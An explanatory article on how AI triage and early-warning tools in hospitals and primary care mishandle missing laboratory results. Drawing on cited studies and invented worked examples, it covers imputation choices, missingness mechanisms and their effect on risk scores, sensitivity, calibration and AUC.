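# Missing test results read as low risk: how AI triage fails in health systems

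## How triage models work and why test results are missing

Triage means sorting patients by urgency. *AI Triage in Primary Care* (Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the systematic assessment of a patient's urgency and risk to decide the level, timing and pathway of care. Triage does not establish a diagnosis. A nurse who sends one patient to a bed and another to the waiting room has decided only who gets attention first and what kind. Hospitals and clinics now do part of this sorting with software that estimates risk from a patient's electronic health record.

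According to *Characterizing and Managing Missing Structured Data in Electronic Health Records*, missing values often outnumber observed ones in these records. The central error in AI triage is to treat a missing test result as a normal one, or an untested patient as a healthy one. The patient then gets a low risk score without having been tested, and that score makes testing less likely.

### From inputs to an action

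An AI triage tool uses recorded facts about a patient (the inputs) to compute a risk score, the probability of some bad outcome. Patients who score above a threshold get a flag, an alert or a place nearer the front of the queue.

*AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this type that three US emergency departments adopted between 2021 and 2023. Its inputs are age, sex, means of arrival, five vital signs, the main complaint and the patient's active medical problems. The software uses these to estimate three probabilities: that the patient will die in hospital or need intensive care, that the patient will need emergency surgery, and that the patient will need to be admitted. If either of the first two reaches its threshold, the software recommends acuity level 1 or 2, the most urgent. Otherwise, the probability of admission guides the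 choice among levels 3 to 5. The nurse sees the recommendation and the reasons for it, and may overrule it.

High-acuity patients get an immediate evaluation, while low-acuity patients commonly go to a fast-track area without beds. After the three departments adopted the software, the share of visits at levels 4 and 5, the low-acuity levels, rose from 23.9% to 35.4%. Levin and colleagues, some of whom work for the diagnostics company Danaher, count this as a gain in efficiency, and it may well be one. But a patient whose acuity is underestimated would also go to the fast track.

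### Kinds of triage tool

Hospital staff use early-warning scores to monitor patients who are already on a ward. In Britain, staff add up points for vital signs to get the National Early Warning Score 2 (NEWS2), which runs from 0 to 20. A patient who scores 7 or more needs urgent review by a senior clinician, according to *Performance of machine learning versus the national early warning score*. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* points out that NEWS2 is limited because it leaves out laboratory results, age and frailty.

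Machine-learning scores use far more inputs. Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025), in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, trained theirs on 901,491 admissions. It uses 97 inputs, including laboratory values, to predict death on the ward or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. Raising the threshold reduced false alarms but missed more deteriorations. Of the scores that preceded a deterioration within 24 hours, 51.8% reached the moderate-risk threshold of 93 and 38.6% reached the high-risk threshold of 97. Of the scores above the moderate-risk threshold, 9.0% preceded a deterioration, compared with 14.2% of those above the high-risk threshold.

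Sepsis alerts do the same for a single condition, a disordered response to infection that damages the organs. The best known is the Epic Sepsis Model, from the health-record vendor Epic. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) report in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that, by Epic's count, the model's second version was live at 78 health care organisations in May 2025. The model produces a new score between 0 and 100 every 15 minutes, and each health system picks its own threshold. In a preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the threshold of 25 that Epic recommends for a first evaluation. The model flagged 62% of the hospital stays with sepsis, and it wrongly flagged about six stays for every one it flagged correctly.

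Acuity models in emergency departments, such as the one that Levin and colleagues studied, run on arrival and need no laboratory results.

General practices also have to sort written requests from patients. Alamoudi and colleagues cite figures showing that patients in England submitted about 2.7 million online consultations in October 2023 and 8.3 million in October 2025. AI triage in general practice uses the patient's own account to recommend self-care, a routine review, an urgent appointment or emergency care. Alamoudi and colleagues distinguish it from symptom checkers, which advise the public directly and often without a clinician's oversight, and from decision support, which gives alerts and scores to clinicians, though one product may combine them. Not all of these products use machine learning. The four studies in the systematic review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled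 triage tools in primary care* all tested rule-based or decision-tree tools.

Language models give triage advice in free text, with no visible score or threshold. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health for consumers in January 2026, and Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai tested it on 60 written cases under 16 sets of conditions. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports that its advice was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies. One of the conditions the team varied was whether a case included laboratory results, according to Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies*. Other models have done better on a narrower set of respiratory cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that the share of high-risk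 cases given advice that was not urgent enough ranged from 8% for ChatGPT-5.5 to 22% for Grok 4.1.

### Test results as inputs and as labels

A test result can matter to a triage model in two places. One is as an input, where a lactate or white-cell count helps set the score of a patient currently in the hospital. If the result is missing, the software must still produce a score, so its designers have to decide how to handle the gap. Dutta and colleagues replaced an empty oxygen field with "room air", which amounts to assuming that the patient needed no extra oxygen, and left all other blanks for the algorithm to handle.

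Missing tests can also make the training labels wrong. A model learns from past patients, and its training data must label each one as having had the bad outcome or not. For eCARTv5, the label hardly differs from what actually happened, because hospitals record deaths and transfers to intensive care whatever tests the patient had. For sepsis, the two can differ. Under the definition that Tuttle and colleagues share with the developers of the Epic model, a hospital stay counts as sepsis only if clinicians ordered a body-fluid culture and antibiotics, and the patient's score on a short organ-failure scale rose by at least two points. A septic patient for whom nobody ordered a culture is therefore labelled as not having sepsis. Tuttle and colleagues concede that their definition may have missed cases.

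The number of sepsis cases counted depends heavily on the definition used. Dutta and colleagues applied three established definitions to the same 198,494 hospital encounters and found 5,832, 3,881 and 2,366 cases. Among the 135,163 emergency visits that ended without admission, the same definitions gave 374, 6 and 44 cases.

A blank input distorts one patient's score, but a wrong label in the training data can distort every score the model produces. It also distorts the model's evaluation, because evaluators usually check the scores against the same kind of label.

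### Sensitivity, calibration and AUC

The eight patients below are invented. The threshold is 25%. Patient F had the condition, but nobody ran the test that would have revealed it.

| Patient | Risk score | Flagged | True outcome | Recorded label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | yes | ill | ill |
| B | 60% | yes | well | well |
| C | 40% | yes | ill | ill |
| D | 30% | yes | well | well |
| E | 10% | no | well | well |
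| F | 5% | no | ill | well |
| G | 4% | no | well | well |
| H | 1% | no | well | well |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags. If three patients have the condition and the model flags two of them, its sensitivity is 67%.

Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. The four flagged patients have an average score of 50%, and two of them are ill, so the scores match the outcomes exactly. The four unflagged patients have an average score of 5%, but one of them is ill, so the model's scores are too low for this group. A real check of calibration needs far larger groups. Some commercial scores are not presented as probabilities. Dutta and colleagues warn that a score of 60 on the sepsis model does not mean a 60% risk.

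The AUC, or C-statistic, is the probability that a random patient with the condition has a higher score than a random patient without it. Random scoring would give 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For example, three ill and five well patients make 15 pairs. If the ill patient has the higher score in 11 of them, the AUC is 0.73. Because the AUC depends on the ranking and not the size of the scores, halving every score would leave it unchanged but ruin the calibration. The AUC also depends on the unit of analysis. Tuttle and colleagues got an AUC of 0.86 when they judged each hospital stay by its highest relevant score, and 0.62 when they judged the model's predictions hour by hour.

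Evaluators usually have only the recorded labels, and so would count Patient F as healthy. The same model's sensitivity then rises to 100%, its AUC rises to 0.92 (11 of 12 pairs), and its low scores look, if anything, slightly too high, because its one dangerous mistake is no longer counted as a mistake.

### Reasons for a blank

An empty field can have any of these causes:

- A clinician judged the test unnecessary. Usually nothing pointed to disease. Overmars, Niemantsverdriet and colleagues (2022), in *A Wolf in Sheep’s Clothing*, give the example of C-reactive protein (CRP), a marker of inflammation, which nobody ordered because the patient had no fever. But a test is also unnecessary when the disease is obvious. Nobody needs an antibody test for a patient with visible shingles, and there the absent value would most likely have been abnormal.
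- The test was not available. A laboratory that closes at night leaves no night-time results.
- The patient could not afford it. Gurupur, Hooshmand and colleagues (2025), in *Incompleteness of Electronic Health Records*, cite evidence that records are systematically less reliable for patients who delayed or limited their care because of cost.
- The patient refused, or never went for the test. In US insurance claims this leaves the same trace as a test that no physician ordered, namely none, as *Supplementing claims data with outpatient laboratory test results to improve confounding adjustment* explains.
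- The result is pending. A model that recalculates every 15 minutes may run several times between the blood draw and the laboratory's report, each time with the field still empty.
- Another institution did the test. Patients who use several health systems leave gaps in the records of each.
- Somebody did the test, but the result never reached the record. At German university hospitals, *Challenges in detecting and predicting adverse drug events* lists unconnected laboratory systems and test codes that did not match among the possible causes. Staff may also write down only abnormal findings. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, examined a pneumonia dataset in which 91% of patients had no heart rate on file, and concluded that these were the patients whose heart rate was normal.

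Some test results are missing only because of how an order form is laid out. *Characteristics of hospital differences in missing of clinical laboratory test results* compares two Japanese hospitals. One often bundled the test for ALP, a liver enzyme, with other liver tests and the other did not, which probably explains part of the difference in how often their patients lacked an ALP result.

The data seldom show why a particular result is missing. A request for an X-ray normally includes the clinical question ("pneumonia?"), but a laboratory order usually does not, as Overmars and colleagues note. The reasoning behind an ordered laboratory test is therefore mostly lost, and a test that nobody ordered has no request form at all.

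### Three statistical classes of missing data

Statisticians classify missing data by what the missingness depends on, using a scheme Donald Rubin published in 1976. In Gurupur and colleagues' notation, M is the fact that a value is missing, X is the data in the record, and Y is the unseen value.

Data are missing completely at random if the chance of a blank is the same for every patient: P(M | X, Y) = P(M). *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data* (Digitale, Franzon and colleagues) gives the example of a technician who forgets to enter a result for reasons unrelated to the patient. Patients with and without a result are then alike on average.

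Data are missing at random if the chance that a value is missing (M) depends only on the recorded data (X) and not also on the value itself (Y), so P(M | X, Y) = P(M | X). Suppose a ward records every patient's temperature, and measures CRP in everyone above 38°C and in a randomly chosen tenth of the others. Two patients with the same temperature then have the same chance of being tested, whatever their CRP. An analyst can estimate the missing values from tested patients with similar temperatures.

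Data are missing not at random if the chance that a value is missing (M) depends on the value itself (Y), even after accounting for the recorded data (X): P(M | X, Y) ≠ P(M | X). Digitale and colleagues give the example of a lactate level that nobody measured because the clinician expected it to be normal. That expectation is based partly on things nobody records, such as how the patient looked, and a good clinician's expectation will be fairly accurate.

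Results that are "missing not at random" would not necessarily have been normal. A clinician may not order a lactate test because the patient seems well, but a patient who skips a test because of its price may be sicker than tested patients with the same recorded data. Both are cases of informative missingness, in which the absence of a value carries information about the patient or the care given.

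Chen and colleagues note that data missing at random are hard to distinguish in practice from data missing not at random. The difficulty is also one of principle, because checking whether the blanks depend on the unseen values would require those values. According to *Prediction Pipeline Selection for Incomplete Clinical Data*, the mechanism in clinical data is rarely known and often mixed, so the blanks in a single column of lactate results may include both forgotten entries and tests that a clinician had good reason to skip.

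## What an absent test result says about a patient

Untested patients are healthier on average than tested ones, a pattern found in several large datasets. Clinicians mostly order tests for people they are worried about, so the lack of an order often means that nobody was worried. But patients go untested for very different reasons, and for some tests the untested patients are sicker on average.

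### Sicker patients have more results on file

To compare the health of patients with many and few test results, researchers need a measure of health that does not come from those results. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, used the grade that anaesthesia staff give each patient before a procedure. Staff base this grade on a direct assessment and can also use information from relatives and records from other institutions. Among 10,000 patients, those whose severe disease constantly threatened their lives had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results in the preceding year as healthy patients, after adjustment for age, sex, diagnosis, procedure and type of admission. A quarter of the sample had no laboratory results.

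Patients in the pregnancy and childbirth category averaged 6.3 days with results, more than patients with circulatory disease (5.2) or tumours (3.3). Pregnant women have routine blood tests, so a patient with results on many days is not necessarily ill.

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, tested whether having a laboratory test on file predicted a patient's survival three years later. They studied 272 tests in the 669,452 patients whom two Boston hospitals treated over one year. After adjustment for age, sex and race, having the test on file predicted survival for 233 of the 272. For 211 of those 233, patients with the test were more likely to die. Blood gases, which clinicians measure in people who are struggling to breathe, had some of the strongest associations.

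The white-cell count shows how large such a difference can be. About a third of the patients (34.0%) had one during the year, and 92.9% of these survived, compared with 95.0% of all patients. By subtraction, about 96.1% of the patients without a count survived, so their death rate was about 3.9%, against 7.1% for the tested patients. A model can make good use of that gap, but there were almost twice as many untested patients as tested ones, so about half of all deaths occurred among patients with no white-cell count that year.

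In a second experiment, Agniel and colleagues compared how well a test's result and its timing predicted survival. Timing meant the hour, the day of the week and the interval since the previous test of the same kind. One or both improved the prediction for 174 tests, and for 118 of these the timing predicted survival better than the result did. Patients with a normal white-cell count at 4 am had a survival rate of 85.4%, compared with 91.4% for patients with an abnormally high count at 4 pm, because doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night. The comparison shows that a clinician's decision to test carries information, but it does not measure how untested patients fared, because a test that never took place has no timing.

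Agniel and colleagues kept their models simple, and their data are now two decades old. *Preserving Informative Presence* found that the decision to order tests slightly improved predictions even when a model already included vital signs. An early-warning model that used five vital signs and age had an AUC of 0.831. When the researchers added a yes-or-no input for whether anyone had ordered laboratory tests, without any of the results, the AUC rose to 0.849. The gain is small, but the input takes no extra effort to collect. *Clinical Context Is More Important than Data Quantity*, a study of 24,359 patients, concludes that preserving the natural pattern of test ordering may help accuracy more than trying to obtain complete data.

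How informative a missing result is also depends on whether the test is routine at the time. *Prediction of postoperative infections by strategic data imputation and explainable machine learning* tracked four laboratory tests in the days after surgery. Results were missing least often on the first day. The association between having a CRP test and developing an infection then grew steadily, and by day 7 the odds of having the test were about six times as high in patients who developed an infection as in those who did not. If staff test nearly everyone on the first day, an order that day is weak evidence about any one patient. A week later, an order probably means that staff suspect an infection, although some of the day-7 tests may have been follow-ups of infections they had already found.

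### Tests whose absence goes with higher risk

For 22 of the 272 tests in the Boston data, patients who had the test on file were more likely to survive than those who did not. These included tests for cholesterol, other blood fats and prostate-specific antigen, which the two hospitals typically ordered at routine check-ups. A patient without a cholesterol result may not have had a check-up. *Supplementing claims data with outpatient laboratory test results* gives a second reason the result may be missing: patients with acute coronary events are less likely to have an outpatient cholesterol test available. A model that treated a missing cholesterol result as a sign of health would therefore underestimate the risk for some of these patients.

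Some patients go untested because they are dying. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues, 2026) lists death, discharge and comfort care as events that can end a patient's chance of having a test. The result field is empty both for a patient who recovered and went home before the blood draw and for one who died before it.

Other results are missing even though a clinician ordered the test. *Therapeutic turnaround times for common laboratory tests in a tertiary hospital* followed 418 orders through a Kenyan hospital in 2018, and 62 of them never led to a result that reached the clinical team. Staff lost order forms, samples and printouts, and some samples clotted. Only one patient declined testing. In *Laboratory testing improves diagnosis and treatment outcomes in primary health care facilities*, 250 of 971 ordered tests had no result. Of the 721 results that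 arrived, 264 (36.6%) led to a change in diagnosis, treatment or both. If the missing results were similar, about 90 of them would also have changed a patient's diagnosis or treatment.

Patients whose results were lost should, on average, resemble patients whose results were recorded, because the same clinicians ordered their tests for the same reasons. If a model assumes they are as healthy as people nobody thought to test, it ignores the concern that led a clinician to order the test.

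### The 500-fold difference in Ontario

Canadian data strongly support the idea that untested people tend to be healthier. Talarico, McIsaac and colleagues (2026), in *A methodological framework to account for missing laboratory data*, linked health records for all adults in Ontario in 2019, more than 10.5 million people, and examined 24 laboratory tests. During the year, 54.7% of the adults had at least one of these tests, and 1.1% of all the adults died within a year. The risk of death was 500 times as high among people with a test order as among people without one.

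Talarico and colleagues' abstract does not explain how they calculated the ratio. If they simply compared death rates, the other figures imply a risk of about 2.0% for tested people and about 0.004% for untested people. The lower rate would mean roughly 190 deaths a year among 4.8 million adults, and accidents alone would probably kill more than that. The ratio may therefore come from a statistical model. Alternatively, tests done during a person's final illness may count. Most people who die in hospital have blood taken first, which would move them into the tested group shortly before death.

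Even so, the direction of the finding is hardly in doubt. In a province with public health insurance, most adults who go a year without a blood test are well. Test orders also helped Talarico and colleagues predict death accurately. Their final model had an AUC of 0.911, though it used test results as well as orders.

The Ontario ratio does not carry over to triage, because a triage tool scores only people who have already sought care or are in a hospital bed. Ontario's untested adults include millions of people who may have had no reason to see a doctor that year. The Boston cohort is closer to triage, since everyone in it had at least one clinical encounter. There, the death rate of patients with a white-cell count was only 1.8 times that of patients without one. The two studies also differ in length of follow-up, number of tests and other ways, so the figures are not strictly comparable.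 But the drop from 500 to 1.8 suggests that much of the Ontario difference reflects whether people needed medical care at all.

The ratio also does not distinguish between the reasons people went untested. A few thousand people who were ill and could not get to a laboratory would barely change an average over 4.8 million people.

### Measuring tests that nobody ordered

All these studies compare the outcomes of tested and untested patients, so none of them can show what the missing results would have been. *Prediction-based Inference in Electronic Health Record (EHR)-linked Biobanks with Clinically Informative Outcomes* (2026) gives HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, as an example of a result that is missing not at random, because clinicians are more likely to order the test for patients they suspect of having diabetes.

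Suppose that 400 of 1,000 patients have an HbA1c result and that 100 of those results are high. Anywhere from 0 to 600 of the other patients could have high blood sugar, and the record would look the same. The share of all patients with high blood sugar is therefore between 10% and 70%. An analyst can get a single figure, 25%, by assuming that untested patients resemble tested ones, but nothing in the record can confirm that assumption. Shahin and colleagues prove more generally that when the decision to test depends on the value itself, the record does not determine how the values are distributed among untested patients. Testing everyone would solve this problem, but adding more patients or using a better algorithm would not.

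*Imputing missing laboratory results may return erroneous values* (2023) describes a small study in which researchers obtained the results of 14 biochemistry tests for 434 patients, whether or not a clinician had ordered them. They then compared ordered with unordered results, adjusting for age, sex, other illnesses and the patient's location.

For 9 of the 14 tests, the results differed depending on whether a clinician had ordered the test. In six of these, the ordered results were more abnormal, as expected if clinicians test the patients they are worried about. In the other three, the ordered results were more normal, possibly because clinicians keep ordering a test to monitor patients whose treatment has already brought the value under control. The remaining five tests showed no significant difference, though a sample of 434 could easily be too small to detect a slight one.

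The researchers also used data from the whole hospital to estimate how likely each patient was to have each test. Among the tests that clinicians ordered, results became more abnormal as the estimated likelihood of testing fell. This makes sense if a clinician who orders an unusual test for a patient has seen something that the recorded data do not contain. The finding covers only patients whom a clinician decided to test, so it does not mean that the patients least likely to be tested are the sickest. But if a clinician wanted an unusual test and the result was lost or the laboratory was closed, the missing result was more likely than usual to be abnormal.

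Studies like this are rare because each extra test costs money and somebody has to act on any unexpected abnormal result. The design is valuable because it measures values that would otherwise have to be assumed. This study covered common biochemistry tests but not cultures or scans. It also recorded only the results, not what happened to the patients afterwards, and a sodium level slightly out of range is much less serious than a deterioration.

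### The risk of an untested patient is a weighted average

The findings on both sides fit together once the untested are divided by the reason for the blank. In each of these groups, the number of patients who deteriorate is the size of the group times its risk. Adding up these numbers and dividing by the total number of untested patients gives their overall risk:

P(D | M) = Σ P(r | M) × P(D | M, r)

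D means the patient deteriorates, M means the test result is missing, and r is a reason it is missing. If we don't know why a patient wasn't tested, their risk of deterioration is the average of the risks for each reason, weighted by how common each reason is.

In a hypothetical hospital, 1,000 patients are untested. Of these, 800 went untested because they looked well, and 1% of them, or 8 patients, deteriorate. The other 200 went untested because no test was available, and 10% of them, or 20 patients, deteriorate. Overall, 28 of the 1,000 untested patients deteriorate, or 2.8%.

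If the record shows that a result is missing but not why, a model trained at this hospital will predict a risk of 2.8% for all 1,000 patients. An evaluator who checks its calibration among the untested will find nothing wrong, since 2.8% of them do deteriorate. Yet the prediction is nearly three times the actual risk for the 800 who looked well, and far too low for the 200 who could not get a test. With a threshold of 5%, the model flags none of the 1,000. A nurse who knew why the results were missing could flag the 200 and reach 20 of the 28 patients who will deteriorate.

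Now suppose the hospital sells the model to a clinic without a laboratory, where every blank means that no test was available. The true risk of an untested patient there is 10%, and the model still gives 2.8%, which understates the risk by a factor of 3.6. The disease and the care are the same in both places, and only the mix of reasons has changed:

| Share of blanks caused by an unavailable test | True risk of untested patients | True risk relative to a score of 2.8% |
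|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 0.4 times |
| 20% | 2.8% | equal |
| 50% | 5.5% | 2.0 times |
| 100% | 10.0% | 3.6 times |

The same shift can occur within one hospital if lack of access leaves one group of patients untested more often than another, or if testing practices change after the model goes into use.

The example also shows why better prediction from missing results doesn't prove that using them is safe. Suppose the original hospital has another 1,000 patients who did have the test, and 6% of them deteriorate. Untested patients as a whole then have less than half the risk of tested ones. A model given only whether each patient was tested would reach an AUC of about 0.60, which is better than chance. But it would rank the 200 patients who could not get a test below every tested patient, even though their risk is higher. Its gain in overall accuracy comes from the other 800 untested patients.

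A hospital that knows only the average risk among its patients with missing results could overlook a small group in serious danger. A group cannot have more deteriorations than there are in total, so its risk cannot exceed the average divided by the group's share of these patients. When the average is 2.8%, a group that makes up 20% of them can have a risk of at most 14%, but a group that makes up 5% can have a risk as high as 56%.

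Real models have other inputs, which reduce the problem. If a patient who could not get a lactate test also has a fast pulse and low blood pressure, the model can use those signs to raise the score. The rule then applies among patients with the same recorded data, and the size of the problem depends on how much risk the other inputs fail to capture. That risk may be small for conditions that show up in the vital signs. It will be larger for conditions that a blood test reveals before the patient looks ill, which are also the conditions where an early result is most useful.

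### When "not tested" is sound evidence of low risk

Under the weighted-average rule, a missing result supports a low risk score if nearly all such results are missing because a clinician decided the test was unnecessary, and if patients left untested for that reason seldom deteriorate.

Whether most missing results reflect a clinician's decision that the test was unnecessary depends on the setting. For a missing result to reflect that decision, someone must have examined the patient, the test must have been affordable and available at that hour, and clinicians there must normally order it when they suspect the condition. If a patient with a sprained ankle has no result for troponin, a marker of heart damage, in an emergency department with a 24-hour laboratory, a clinician probably decided the test was unnecessary. The same missing result is much weaker evidence of that decision in a clinic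 that has to send its samples away.

Measuring the risk among patients whom clinicians chose not to test requires data on an outcome that hospitals record for everyone, such as death, rather than a diagnosis that requires the test.

Even where both conditions hold, a missing result is only indirect evidence of a clinician's opinion. Agniel and colleagues point out that a test done at 4 am reflects the physician's experience, intuition and assessment of the patient, most of which nobody writes down. The lack of an order reflects the same things, including the physician's mistakes. In the invented hospital, 8 of the 800 patients who looked well later deteriorated, and a score that is low because nobody ordered a test will repeat the clinicians' mistake about them. This is a serious weakness in an early-warning score, which is meant to catch the patients whom staff have missed. It matters less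 for software that sorts a queue by what staff already think.

A missing test result is poor evidence of low risk if nobody has examined the patient, the sample was lost, the laboratory was closed, the patient could not pay, or the patient is in comfort care. It is also poor evidence when the test is part of a routine check-up, because its absence may mean the patient lacks care. When the reason is unknown, the average risk of untested patients is a fair estimate only if the mix of reasons is similar to that in the training data. If the mix differs, or nobody has checked, the missing result does not justify lowering the patient's risk score.

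## How a blank input becomes a normal value

Every way of handling a missing test result builds an assumption about the patient into the score, and users often cannot find out which assumption their software makes. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (Gao, Albu and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 16 models that predict bloodstream infection in patients with a central line (a catheter in a large vein). For 11 of them, the developers reported neither how much data was missing nor how they handled it.

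### One patient without a lactate result

The score below is invented. Its only input is lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen:

log-odds = −4 + 0.8 × lactate (mmol/L)

The risk is 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)), and the hospital flags patients at 10% or above. Suppose a patient's lactate is 4, but nobody has measured it. With the true value, the log-odds would be −0.8 and the risk 31%. The risk reaches 10% at a lactate of about 2.25, so filling the blank with any lower number leaves the patient unflagged.

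| What the software does with the blank | Lactate used | Risk score | Assumption about the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codes it as zero | 0 | 1.8% | The blood contains no lactate |
| Inserts a normal value | 1.0 | 3.9% | The test would have been normal |
| Inserts the average of tested patients | 2.0 | 8.3% | The patient is a typical tested patient |
| Carries yesterday's result forward | 1.2 | 4.6% | Nothing has changed since yesterday |
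| Estimates it from other recorded data | 2.1 | 8.9% | The patient is like tested patients with the same recorded data |
| Adds a missingness indicator | any | 2.8% | The patient has the average risk of untested patients |
| Lets a decision tree route it | none | 2.9% | The patient belongs with the group that untested patients most resembled |

The last two rows use the invented hospital from the previous section, where 2.8% of untested patients deteriorate.

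All seven scores are below the threshold. Only carrying forward and estimating use information about this particular patient. Carrying forward could have given a higher score if yesterday's lactate had been high, and estimating could have done so if the vital signs had been alarming. The other five methods give every untested patient the same score.

### Zeros, and the pneumonia patients with no heart rate

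No living patient has a lactate of zero, but in the invented formula a zero produces the lowest possible score. A model trained on data that already contain such zeros can instead learn a separate risk for the value zero. Chen and colleagues found a case in the pneumonia dataset mentioned earlier, in which 91% of patients had no heart rate on file.

Chen and colleagues trained an explainable boosting machine to predict death from pneumonia. This type of model adds up a separate contribution from each input, so anyone can plot an input's contribution as a curve. The curve for heart rate was high for very slow hearts (10 to 30 beats a minute) and very fast ones (125 to 200), as expected. But it was also raised between 38 and 125, the range they treat as normal, where it was flat and added 0.22 to the predicted risk on the log-odds scale. The lowest point of the curve, −0.04, was at a heart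 rate of zero.

The dataset contained no heart rates between 38 and 125. Whoever prepared it had coded missing heart rates as zero, and the patients with missing values were those whose hearts were beating normally. The model had learned the risk of a normal heart rate correctly but attached it to zero. It had no data between 38 and 125, so it estimated the risk there from the dangerous extremes on either side. Chen and colleagues expect that boosted trees, random forests and neural networks would mostly make the same mistake. Earlier users of the dataset had not noticed the problem.

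The gap between 0.22 and −0.04 multiplies a patient's predicted odds of death by about 1.3. This does no harm as long as staff leave normal heart rates blank. If the model is used in a hospital where monitors record every heart rate, patients with a normal pulse will get scores that are too high. A patient whose pulse nobody has taken will get the lowest risk contribution on the curve.

Chen and colleagues corrected the model without retraining it, by editing the heart-rate curve. They lowered the section from 38 to 125 to about the level the model had learned for zero, and kept it flat because they did not know how heart rates were distributed within that range. They say the result is similar to filling the blanks with values spread evenly between 38 and 125 and retraining the model. They would have preferred to record the true heart rates, but this is seldom possible afterwards.

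The edit corrects the scores of patients with a measured, normal heart rate but leaves the low contribution at zero unchanged, so a patient whose heart rate is blank for some other reason still gets a low risk score.

### Normal values and averages

Normal-value imputation assumes that a clinician skipped the test because the result would have been normal. Sun (2024) compared ways of handling blanks in an early-warning model at Duke University Hospital. For this method, Sun filled each blank with the midpoint of the test's normal range. The range for lactate was 0.5 to 2.2, so a blank became 1.35. In the invented score, that value gives a risk of 5.1%, and even the upper limit of normal gives only 9.6%, so no normal value would get the patient flagged. Sun notes that the method works properly only when its assumption is true.

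Filling in the average of tested patients seldom helps a patient in danger, even though it looks more cautious because tested patients are usually sicker than untested ones. A hospital sets its threshold to pick out a minority of patients, so an average value will usually fall below it.

Filling blanks with an average can also distort the scores of patients who did have the test. Chen and colleagues found this in intensive care data on the P/F ratio, which compares the oxygen in a patient's arterial blood with the oxygen in the air they breathe. In these data, a ratio near 1,000 or above indicated good lungs. Clinicians can pinch a patient's fingertip, and if the colour returns quickly, they do not measure the ratio. The ratio was missing for 60% of patients, and every blank had been filled with the average of the others, 323.6.

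Most of the patients with the filled-in value of 323 had healthy lungs, so the model predicted a low risk there, about as low as at 1,000, and a much higher risk just below and just above it. A patient with a measured ratio of about 323 is at raised risk but gets the same low score as the healthy patients whose value was filled in. Editing the curve cannot fix this, because one point on it represents two groups with different risks. Chen and colleagues recommend giving blanks their own code, such as −1. They also note that the error hardly reduced the model's accuracy, since most of the patients at that point were at low risk.

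### Old results and estimates from other data

Many hospital tools fill in a missing result by carrying the last one forward. Digitale and colleagues point out that this matches how clinicians treat many measurements, because they measure again if they expect an important change. Carrying a result forward works best for values that change slowly. In their data from a paediatric intensive care unit, variables that were more stable over time tended to have smaller errors when carried forward (correlation −0.92).

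Software that fills a gap by carrying forward the last result can underestimate risk in a patient who had a normal result yesterday and has deteriorated since without being retested. Other patients have no earlier result to carry forward. *The SOFA score*, a review of a widely used organ-failure scale, notes that the method does not work for values missing on the first day. The software then needs a second rule, which is often to assume a normal value, and this can also underestimate the patient's risk.

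Imputation from other variables estimates the missing result from the patient's recorded data. The estimate may come from a regression, a random forest or an average over the most similar patients. A fast pulse or low blood pressure can raise the estimated lactate. The standard versions assume data are missing at random. If a clinician skipped the test because of something reassuring that nobody recorded, the estimate will tend to be too abnormal. If the patient looked ill in a way nobody recorded but the laboratory was closed, the estimate will tend to be too normal.

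Chen and colleagues conclude that more elaborate methods could be even more harmful than filling in the average. They filled the missing P/F ratios with a random forest and with a nearest-neighbour method. The true values were probably near 1,000, but both methods inserted lower ones. This spread healthy patients across the range that indicates poor lungs, which lowered the predicted risk for patients who really had poor lungs. The average had distorted the curve at a single point, but these methods distorted it anywhere from 0 to 800.

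A single estimate also doesn't show how uncertain it is. In multiple imputation, the software draws several plausible values instead of one. Suppose the draws for the invented patient are 1.0, 1.4, 2.0 and 4.0. Their average is 2.1, which gives the risk of 8.9% in the table. If the software instead calculates a risk for each draw (3.9%, 5.3%, 8.3% and 31%) and averages the risks, the result is 12.1% and the patient is flagged. The second result is higher because risk rises more and more steeply over this range, so the high draw raises the average risk more than the low draws reduce it. Digitale and colleagues tested both procedures, with 30 draws for each blank.

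### Missingness indicators and decision trees

A missingness indicator is an extra input, M, which is 1 if the result is missing and 0 otherwise. The invented score becomes:

log-odds = −4 + 0.8 × lactate + b × M

Training adjusts b until the average predicted risk for untested patients matches the share of them who deteriorated. If that share is 2.8%, b is about −0.35 when blanks are filled with 1.0 and about −1.15 when they are filled with 2.0. The risk score is 2.8% either way, so the fill value no longer affects it.

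This is better in one respect, because it replaces a guess about untested patients' results with a measured fact about those patients. But the patient whose unmeasured lactate is 4 now scores 2.8%, lower than the 3.9% from assuming a normal value.

Indicators, which record only whether each test was done, carry a good deal of information in intensive care. *A New Insight Into Missing Data in Intensive Care Unit Patient Profiles* (2019) examined 36 laboratory tests in records from a Boston hospital. A model given only the indicators predicted death within 30 days with an AUC of 0.68. Adding the indicators to models that already had the test results raised the AUC by up to 0.043.

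Developers can avoid inventing a number for a missing result by sorting results into categories. The early-warning score that Duke put into use had four: low, normal, high and unknown. The model learns a separate weight for "unknown". Neural networks can use a missingness embedding, a short list of learned numbers that represents a missing result.

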